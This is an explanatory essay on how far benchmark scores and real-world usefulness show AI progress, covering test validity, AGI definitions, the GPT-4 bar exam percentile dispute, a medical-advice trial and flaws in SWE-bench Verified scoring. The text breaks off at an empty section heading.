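# Benchmark results and real-world utility as evidence of AI progress

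## What the two kinds of evidence are, and what they are evidence for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these systems today are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then answer questions, write software or carry out instructions. Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, and investors, journalists and lawmakers follow them. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and therefore carry heavier legal duties.

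People arguing about how far AI has come cite two kinds of evidence, benchmark scores and usefulness. Usefulness means whether people who have access to AI systems choose to use them and get more done as a result.

The argument from scores, in its simplest form, is that societies set examinations to find out who is competent to practise law or medicine, and an AI system that passes those examinations therefore has that competence. The argument from usefulness is that employers pay for certain tasks because the tasks take skill, and people now hand those tasks to an AI system and are satisfied with the results, so the system must have the skill. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued from usefulness in remarks that appear in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He said that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a user's tasks to about 80%, and that people now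 had to rebuild their way of working around them. People often go on from either argument to the much larger conclusion that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability, is near or already here.

### From a score to a claim

A benchmark consists of tasks, a scoring rule and an aggregate score. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the example of a small test of continuing number sequences. One task, or item, asks for the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The scoring rule assigns an error of 0 to the correct answer, 21, and an error of 1 to any other answer. The aggregate score is the average error over all items. Psychological tests for people have the same parts, which is one reason readers so easily interpret benchmark results as they would a person's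 test results.

That average describes performance only on those items, scored by that rule. Salaudeen and colleagues show how quickly people draw broader conclusions from it. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and so scores 75%. An evaluator concludes from this that the system is proficient in competition-level algebra. Someone else then claims that it has human-level mathematical reasoning. This last claim needs far more support than the score itself, but nobody has collected any new data.

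Salaudeen and colleagues prefer narrowing the claim to discarding the benchmark. They consider it reasonable to infer from olympiad results that a system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because olympiad problems often draw on such techniques. That is generous, since the contest by custom keeps to pre-university mathematics, and even this modest inference needs checking. But they are surely right that it matters how far a claim goes beyond what the benchmark tests. A claim of expert human reasoning also covers common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and olympiad answers are little evidence of those.

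In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) describes two steps, one from a measurement to the ability it measured and another from that ability to whatever one actually cares about.

In sprinting, both steps are nearly exact. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, and the stopwatch measures more or less what people mean by "fast". The choice of distance matters little, although longer races depend more on endurance and shorter ones more on acceleration.

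Ability is much harder to measure in football than in sprinting. A stopwatch measures a footballer's running speed as exactly as a sprinter's, so the first step holds, but speed is only loosely related to being good at football, and it matters more for a winger than for a goalkeeper. For agility or vision, even the first step fails. A coach can invent an agility drill and count the points, but a player with twice the points doesn't necessarily have twice the agility. Overall ability is some mixture of these traits, and the mixture changes with the player's position and the team's style.

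How much this matters depends on what one wants to conclude. Loose steps still roughly preserve order. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50% better. Lewis argues that claims about size, such as "twice as capable" or "progress is speeding up", need both steps to be very tight, while claims about rank can hold even when the steps are fairly loose. Much of the public argument about AI concerns size and speed.

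The second step can also be nonlinear. Lewis suggests that nearly all the value of an aircraft's autopilot may lie in the last fraction of a percent of reliability, with everything below that equally useless. For scientific breakthroughs the reverse may hold, since a system that succeeded only occasionally would already change a great deal. The same ten-point rise in a score could therefore add almost no value in one field and a great deal in another.

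### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before anyone tested a language model. They call the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure a construct. Legal reasoning and anxiety are both constructs, and a test score is only a sign of the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct. *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, who had reviewed 445 AI benchmarks for construct validity, gives an everyday example of a score that lacks it. LinkedIn tells players of its puzzle games that they are smarter than 95% of chief executives, based on how quickly they finished a puzzle.

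*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the idea its standard form. Its main example is a questionnaire whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they are unrelated.) That correlation is enough if the psychologist only wants to predict sweating, but a psychologist who says the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety also has to rule out other explanations. For example, the questionnaire might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat at bad marks.

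So the psychologist checks what else the scores correlate with. In the example, they also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is (0.45), with how badly the student thinks under painful electric shocks (0.55) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68). They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, although they should if ambition were the explanation. The evidence supports the anxiety interpretation because it fits all of these results, including the near-zero correlations.

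Predictive validity is simpler. It is the degree to which a score forecasts performance outside the test. An investigator gives the test, waits, measures the outcome of interest and computes the correlation. The content of the test does not matter. An employer does not care whether a worker can handle blocks, as Cronbach and Meehl remark, but a score on a block test may forecast something the employer does care about.

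A benchmark could have predictive validity without much construct validity, or the reverse. A set of coding puzzles might forecast quite well which model programmers will prefer next month, even if nobody could name the ability the puzzles test. A sound measure of legal reasoning might forecast little about work in a law office, where a lot depends on getting the facts out of the client. Using a score to argue that a model will be useful at work therefore requires predictive validity. Using it to argue that the model has "reasoning" or "general intelligence" requires construct validity, because there is no single later outcome to check the claim against.

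Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service widened the idea in 1989. He treated validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and decisions that people base on scores. No test is therefore valid in itself, because the same test can support one conclusion well and another badly. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) also describes two problems that make a test less valid. The test may leave out important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or something outside the construct may affect the scores (construct-irrelevant variance). For example, difficult prose in a history exam lowers the scores of poor readers who know their history, and a well-known passage in a reading test raises the scores of people who have read it before.

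Both faults have close counterparts in AI. Bean and colleagues point out that many benchmarks require answers in a particular data format, so a model that is bad at the format can look incapable of the task itself. The familiar passage corresponds to contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers.

Researchers disagree about how demanding construct validity should be. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that the construct must really exist and must cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because researchers who examine their inner workings have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, and have found no robust counterpart of reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben also finds Messick's account insufficient, because it concerns whether people may draw a conclusion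 from a score and offers little help in defining "reasoning". Freiesleben returns to Cronbach and Meehl's view that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of expected relations to other abilities and to observable behaviour.

Psychologists have mapped many of the relations between human abilities. People who reason well also tend to have good working memory and fast processing speed, among other things, so a narrow test supports fairly broad guesses about the person who took it. Freiesleben would start from these human relations when testing language models, partly because readers will understand words like "reasoning" in the human sense anyway, but concedes that the relations may differ in a machine. If abilities that occur together in people don't occur together in AI systems, we can infer much less from a model's score than from a person's.

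### Capability and utility

Messick used "score" to mean any systematic summary of observations, including school drop-out rates. By that standard, the number of people who use an AI product is also a score, and the same two steps apply. The first is to infer utility, the benefit people get from a system in actual use, from that number. If the speaker wants to establish capability, the second is to infer it from utility, but inference between the two is unreliable in both directions.

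A capable AI system may go unused. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries are getting from them. OpenAI sells AI and has an obvious interest in saying that its customers could use more of it, but the gap can have ordinary causes. An office may not have connected the system to its files, or may not trust it with anything important. Lewis raises a similar possibility about programming, where many people changed how they work once AI systems could carry out long coding jobs. Somewhat earlier models may already have been good enough for that change, and the products around them and users' habits may have delayed it. If so, a jump in usefulness would be weak evidence of when the capability arrived.

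A modest system may also be widely useful. OpenAI says that the first version of ChatGPT could answer simple questions, and that the company was shocked by how quickly people adopted it. Lewis's football example suggests that small differences in ability can also have large results. The greatest players can have ten or more times the earnings and championships of the rest, but Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional or kick the ball ten times harder. One possible reason is that winners take most of the prizes. A model that dominates a market could likewise be only a little better than its rivals.

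None of this makes utility the inferior measure. Lewis concludes that economic measures may be the least bad summary of AI progress because it is clear why anyone should care about them, since a doubling of unemployment matters in a way that a doubling of some index may not. The amount a customer will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to that customer, but not how much more capable the model has become.

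### Definitions of AGI

Which measure bears on general intelligence depends on what one means by it, and the leading definitions differ more than their common label suggests.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, has the most demanding definition of AGI. In an interview with the newsletter Big Technology, he defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Such a system would have to be able to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, not just prove one. The DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI that Hassabis co-directs, uses nearly the same definition in its launch essay, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

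On this definition, the most telling evidence would be original discoveries and an absence of odd failures. Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* quotes Hassabis on systems that win olympiad medals but make mistakes in elementary maths when someone words the question in a certain way. Hassabis said a truly general system should not be so "jagged". The News International's *New AGI benchmark* describes a test he has suggested, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This test fits the definition awkwardly because it looks for a single achievement, which is evidence of all human abilities only if the others reliably come with it, as one might assume they do in a person.

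Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, sets a lower threshold as well. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, while "full AGI" can also compose symphonies and devise scientific theories. Legg told Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that progress towards AGI is hard to measure because AGI is meant to be general, and tests are easiest to build for something specific. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg proposes testing a system on a broad suite of ordinary human tasks, then giving teams of people full access to it for months to look for weak points. The result depends on whether anyone can still find a task that typical people can do and the system can't, and hardly at all on the average score.

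OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This makes tests built from paid jobs relevant, along with wages and employment. A system with uneven abilities could meet the definition, since it could fail at a child's puzzle and still outperform people at most of what employers pay for. The definition does not exclude manual work or specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or money. OpenAI's April 2026 principles give AGI less prominence, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

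In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice, rather than as skill at any given task. A developer can get a high score on a familiar task with enough training data, so in his view such a score is weak evidence of intelligence. Evaluators have to use tasks that are new to the system and account for how much experience it needed. Chollet's ARC-AGI series of puzzles applies this idea. In the version that AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes, the system enters an unfamiliar environment without written instructions and must work out the goal and how to reach it.

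Other researchers would replace the yes-or-no question with degrees. *AGI Defined* summarises a proposal from a group at Google, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, that sorts systems by how general they are and how well they perform cognitive tasks. Performance is measured against people, so a "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. To place a system on this scale, evaluators need human results on the same wide range of tasks, which few benchmarks supply. *A Definition of AGI*, by researchers from some thirty institutions, also aims to provide a quantitative framework.

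People who say AGI has arrived do not always say which definition they mean. AGI Society notes that when Brockman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, each said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither named a definition or a test. According to R&D World, Huang had earlier defined AGI as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. One lucky product would meet that definition, and Huang put the odds that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero.

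## Professional exams as evidence of competence

The best-known exam result in AI dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which people in most US states must pass to practise law. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. News outlets and law professors widely repeated the figure and debated what it meant for the legal profession.

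### How researchers marked GPT-4's bar exam

Multiple-choice questions make up half the marks in the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use. Essays account for another 30% and a performance test for 20%, according to Bucerius Law School. In the performance test, candidates receive a set of documents and write something a supervising lawyer might ask for, such as a memo.

OpenAI's collaborators at Casetext, a company that sold AI software to lawyers, and at CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford University, gave GPT-4 the Uniform Bar Exam. It scored 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. Most states that use the exam require 270.

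GPT-4's multiple-choice score is reliable. The model answered about 76% of the questions correctly, and Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later re-examined the whole claim, found almost exactly the same score over 50 runs.

The written score is less reliable. *Just the Beginning*, an article by Chicago-Kent law school about its professor Daniel Martin Katz, explains that Katz and his co-authors graded the essays and the performance test themselves. Katz, Bommarito and Gao report an average of 4.2 out of 6. The graders had no official marking guide, so they compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers that Maryland publishes from candidates who passed. They also knew at first which answers came from the model, although they later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded theirs. Real bar examiners use detailed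 point sheets and first mark 30 practice scripts to make sure they agree with one another.

Even trained examiners with official rules can disagree widely about essays. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three certified Thai bar examiners marked the same 15 answers. When answers to one question reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the legal code, two examiners gave them 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. GPT-4's score of 140 from unofficial graders could therefore be quite inaccurate. But it would have to be 28 points too high to turn the model's pass into a fail, and Martínez does not dispute that it passed.

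### The choice of comparison group

The evidence that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam is much weaker than the evidence that it passed. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. OpenAI's report cites score distributions for most of the other exams it used but gives no source for this one. The original researchers had used figures for people who sat the Illinois bar exam in February 2019, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than candidates in general.

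Martínez recalculated the percentile for other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | about 68th | 86th | about 48th |
| First-time takers | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | about 48th | about 69th | about 15th |

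The two Illinois rows come from published charts. Martínez estimated the other two from the average score of first-time candidates, which is public. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve and inferred its width from other published figures. To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified, he then removed everyone below the pass mark. These estimates could be several points off. But first-time candidates average about 143.8 on each half of the exam, so a written score of 140 is below their average however wide the curve is.

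The same 298 points can therefore put GPT-4 near the top of one group and in the middle of another. The last row is the most useful for comparing the model with practising lawyers, especially its written score, since lawyers spend more of their time writing than answering multiple-choice questions. VnExpress reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion.

Percentiles on a bar exam are an odd measure because a candidate who passes comfortably gains almost nothing by scoring higher, so sensible candidates stop preparing once they expect to pass. GPT-4's score also depends on the prompt and settings. When Martínez simply asked it to answer each question, it got 71% of the multiple-choice questions right. With worked examples and the best settings from his earlier runs, it got nearly 80%. Among people who passed, the first score ranks at the 48th percentile and the second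 at the 82nd.

### Why a pass licenses a person

A licensing exam tests only a small part of a job. The bar exam doesn't test whether a candidate can calm an angry client, notice that a letter is missing from a file or remember what a colleague promised last week. Regulators can leave these skills out because abilities tend to go together in people. Someone who can apply contract law to a page of invented facts can almost certainly hold a conversation, keep track of a case for a month and ask when something is unclear. Most candidates have also spent years in law school, where teachers would have noticed if they couldn't.

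Exam rules protect the inference from a candidate's score to their competence. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* points out that examiners disqualify a candidate who saw the exam the night before, whatever the score. Even if the answers are all correct, they are no longer evidence of what the candidate can do.

GPT-4's other results in the same OpenAI report suggest that its abilities were not correlated in the way people's are. It scored at about the 99th percentile on the verbal section of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for postgraduate study, but only the 54th on the writing section, no better than GPT-3.5. It scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature. On an American mathematics contest for pupils up to about 16, it scored 30 out of 150, the average result of random guessing, yet it scored 60 out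 of 150 on the harder version for older pupils.

Within days of GPT-4's release, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to using professional exams as evidence of a model's competence, in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They suspected contamination in several of OpenAI's exams, though probably not in the bar exam, whose questions seemed to be new. Their deeper objection would apply even without contamination. A language model is trained on so much text that the text includes something close to almost any exam question, so the model can answer with much shallower reasoning than a person would need. Professional exams also give too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and too little to practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the linguist Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for humans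 lack construct validity when applied to bots.

"Shallow reasoning" is no longer an accurate description of how AI systems solve problems, whatever they are doing. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year and requires full written proofs, so a contestant can't get far by recalling similar questions. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 100% on that year's problems, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026) reports that seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

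The point about construct validity holds even if an AI system's reasoning isn't shallow. A teenager with a perfect olympiad score probably also has the curiosity and patience that research takes, but we can't assume the same of an AI system with that score. Evidence that AI can do mathematical research has to come from research, and AI systems have now provided some by proving several open conjectures.

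Defenders of the bar exam as a test for AI reply that it "demonstrates the kind of skills that lawyers need in the real world", a view quoted in Bucerius Law School's account. This argument has considerable merit. A lawyer who doesn't know the limitation period for a claim can ruin a client, and that knowledge is just as useful when a machine supplies it, even if the machine didn't learn it as a student would. Katz and colleagues drew a fairly modest conclusion of this kind, that such models might support the delivery of legal services.

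So the two sides disagree less than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that GPT-4 could be useful to professionals, and they proposed studying how well professionals work with it. The two sides still disagree about how much a model's knowledge is worth without the other abilities a human professional has. Medicine offers an unusually direct test of this question.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

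*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether people make better medical decisions with a language model's help. By the time of the trial, language models could pass medical licensing exams, and many people were asking them about their symptoms.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a patient at home with a health problem. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden and very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that a sensible person should consider.

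The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

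The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models without a human in between. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%. The first figure is close to what their exam results would suggest. The second is much less impressive, though still far better than the 20% expected from guessing.

People using the same models did much worse. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if about a third of the people with a model succeeded, a little under half of those without a model did.

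In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, although they had found one in over 90% of cases when they read the full scenario. Bean and colleagues looked closely at 30 conversations. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

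Participants also lost information between the conversation and their final answer. The models suggested an average of about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

A medical licensing exam doesn't test the ability to interview patients, because each question already gives the patient's age, the relevant symptoms and usually a few test results, and leaves out most of what doesn't matter. Human doctors learn to get this information from patients during their training, so the exam doesn't need to test that skill.

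Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions would have predicted the results. They selected 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's accuracy on them with how well its users did on the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

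They also tried a cheaper substitute for human participants, using a second language model to play the patient and consult the first. These simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3%. Their answers were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores predicted those of real users only weakly for the course of action, and not at all for conditions. A language model playing a patient probably describes its symptoms more clearly than a worried person would.

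The trial's participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine being ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more or less fully. No group consulted a human doctor, so the trial can't show how much of the loss would also have occurred with one. The most important limitation is the models' age. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and the models they tested are now more than two years old. Newer ones may be much better at asking follow-up questions. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between how models perform alone and how they perform in use.

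Part of the result is likely to hold for newer models, because part of the problem was what people chose to type. Bean and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar findings, in which doctors and radiologists did worse with an AI system's help than the system did alone. A strong exam result is therefore poor evidence that a model will help the public make medical decisions, until someone has tested the model with the public.

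### Exam results in 2026

By 2026 the leading models answer almost every question correctly on many written professional exams, especially multiple-choice ones. In July, Business Standard's *LeXi AI, an Indian legal AI, topped AIBE* reported results for the exam that Indian law graduates must pass to practise. GPT-5.5 got 92 of 95 questions right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91 and Claude Opus 4.8 86. The article is a press release promoting LeXi AI, a specialised product that got 94, but a company has little reason to exaggerate its rivals' marks. The questions and answers are public, so the models may have trained on them.

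The best recent evidence on accounting and tax comes from Japan. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) contains 321 questions from six Japanese financial exams held or published between May and August 2026, after all the training cut-off dates that the models' developers had reported. Claude Fable 5, without internet access, scored 97.1% on the first stage of the certified public accountant exam. It got every question right on three other exams, in financial planning, bank counter services and advanced bookkeeping. GPT-6 Astra was close behind on most of them. For comparison, GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four accounting and tax qualifications in 2023.

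The tax accountant exam was the only one still difficult for the leading models. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.4% and GPT-6 Astra 73.7%. This exam consists entirely of essays and long calculations, whereas the first-stage accountancy exam is all multiple choice. The essays may contribute to the difficulty, but so may the detailed tax law the exam covers, since missing knowledge was the most common fault across the whole benchmark. For example, models would state the purpose of a legal provision correctly but fail to list its requirements. Another language model marked the answers, so these scores aren't quite what a Japanese examiner would have given.

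Written law exams have been harder for models elsewhere too. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on Indian law exams with objective questions, by an average of 14 to 25 points on three of them. But on three written papers, all five graders gave the model a lower total than the human. In the Thai study, eight models sat a mock exam of three new essay questions alongside 42 law students, and the examiners did not know that any of the candidates were machines. The models averaged 13.12 out of 30, where the usual pass mark is 15. That average includes both leading models and weaker ones that anyone can download, so it is a poor guide to what the best could do.

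The Japanese results also give defenders of exams some support. When Sugiura and colleagues let the models search the web and run calculations, every model improved, and one of the weakest, GLM 5.3 Flash, went from 57.7% to 87.6%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the same three led with or without tools. Sugiura and colleagues suggest that a model which already knows the field is better at deciding what to look up and how to apply it. If so, a closed-book exam measures knowledge that still matters when a model can look things up.

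A high exam score may not mean that a model can do an accountant's job. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. The models had to find the right files, reconcile accounts and post transactions. Claude Fable 5, which scored 97.1% on the Japanese accountancy exam, came first, but its answers met only 56.4% of the experts' marking criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right on all eight attempts.

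The two numbers aren't directly comparable. One test uses Japanese rules and the other American ones, and a task with a dozen criteria counts as wrong if the model misses a single one. But the gap is too large for scoring alone to explain. Most of the failures that Benchek and colleagues examined in the three best models were reasoning errors, and relatively few came from failing to find the right information or ignoring instructions. A newly qualified accountant would also make mistakes in an unfamiliar company's books, but an employer could reasonably expect them to learn the job within weeks. Passing the exam supports that expectation for a human recruit, but there is no comparable record of what happens after a model passes.

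A pass is still good evidence that a model knows the material and can apply it when someone else has set out the facts. Passing was news in 2023, but nearly every leading model can now do it, so another pass on a multiple-choice exam adds little evidence about any of them. A poor result can be more informative, especially on local law or in a model that looks strong elsewhere. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model that Sugiura and colleagues tested, reportedly beats GPT-6 Astra on a well-known benchmark of computer tasks, 65.7% to 58.2%. But it trailed GPT-6 Astra by ten points on the Japanese exams and scored 48.1% on the tax exam. A Tokyo firm choosing between the two would have learned something from the exams that it could not have learned from the computer tasks.

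## How a benchmark score is produced and what distorts it

A model's benchmark score depends partly on how the benchmark's creators chose and checked the tasks and on how someone later ran the test. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had most of the problems that can arise in this process. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and developers of leading models soon began routinely reporting their scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and recommended that other developers do the same.

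The benchmark consists of 500 tasks from real software projects. Each one began as a bug report or feature request on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and the project's programmers later resolved it. The model receives the report or request and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. A computer then runs two sets of tests that the model doesn't see, one to check that the problem is gone and another to check that everything else still works. The task counts as solved only if the code passes all the tests, though the project's maintainers might still reject code that does. The score is the percentage of tasks the model solves.

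### Tasks and reference answers

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks it could have included, and an unrepresentative sample can make a score too high or too low. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects, so the score overstates the general programming ability of a model that is better at Python than at other languages, and understates that of a model that is worse at Python. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest that developers often use as a benchmark, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) points out that results on such problems would not predict how a model does with larger numbers.

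Their study is the review of 445 benchmarks mentioned earlier. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and used keywords and a language model to narrow these down to 522. A team of 29 experts then picked out the papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter took at least some of their tasks from data that was easy to get. Most papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured it. Two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The review also misses many benchmarks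 that companies released without peer review.

After choosing the tasks, benchmark developers need to decide what counts as a correct answer. Mistakes at this stage usually lower the scores of good models. If 5% of an answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%.

OpenAI had tried to prevent such mistakes. To create SWE-bench Verified, it had three software engineers independently check each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, then selected 500. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

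In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were so narrow that correct solutions could fail. One task concerned a tool that ignored a certain kind of Python annotation. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a programmer who fixed the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, the original fix to a mathematics library dealt with three bugs, and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

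The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. These were tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so they were more likely to be flawed. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every task as described, but failed those 82 because of their flaws, would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so models may have been much closer to the real ceiling than they appeared.

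### Prompts, scaffolds and elicitation

Evaluators rarely run the same benchmark in the same way. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, compares four software packages for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. No two used the same instructions and settings. When Epoch varied these for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, although a test this short could produce such differences by chance.

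The scaffold matters much more on programming tasks. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. According to Epoch, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By comparison, the best score on the benchmark rose six points in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it.

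For downloadable models, the largest differences in score came from the choice of provider, the company that runs the model on its servers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that in Epoch's tests on GPQA Diamond, one such model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others. Scores were low because some providers cut answers off early or returned empty ones, and others rejected requests when too many arrived. Epoch counted a question as wrong if it still got an error after several tries. It doesn't normally do this for the scores it publishes, so the range is wider than readers would usually see.

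Faults like these nearly always make a score too low. Researchers call the work of getting a model's best performance on a test "elicitation", and a model can fail tasks it is able to do if elicitation is poor. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, which matters most when a developer cites it to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

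Too much effort on a scaffold can also distort a score, because developers who keep adjusting it while watching the score may end up with one that suits the benchmark and little else. Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and the leading commercial products to find out the most that AI can do. Both are reasonable, but people often compare the resulting scores as if they measured the same thing.

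Developers also change their methods between releases. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong by the person who wrote OpenAI's audit post, lists many such changes on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on again. OpenAI used only 477 tasks because of technical trouble with the other 23. Leaving those out can matter, because a model that scores 75% on 477 tasks would score about 76% on all 500 if it solved every missing one, and under 72% if it solved none.

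The essay proposes that independent organisations run the tests with published methods, much as Euro NCAP crash-tests cars. This would make scores more comparable and remove some of the temptation to inflate them. But it wouldn't fix flaws in the tasks, and an auditor using a standard scaffold might understate the abilities of a model that its developer had built for a different scaffold.

### Attempts and computing power

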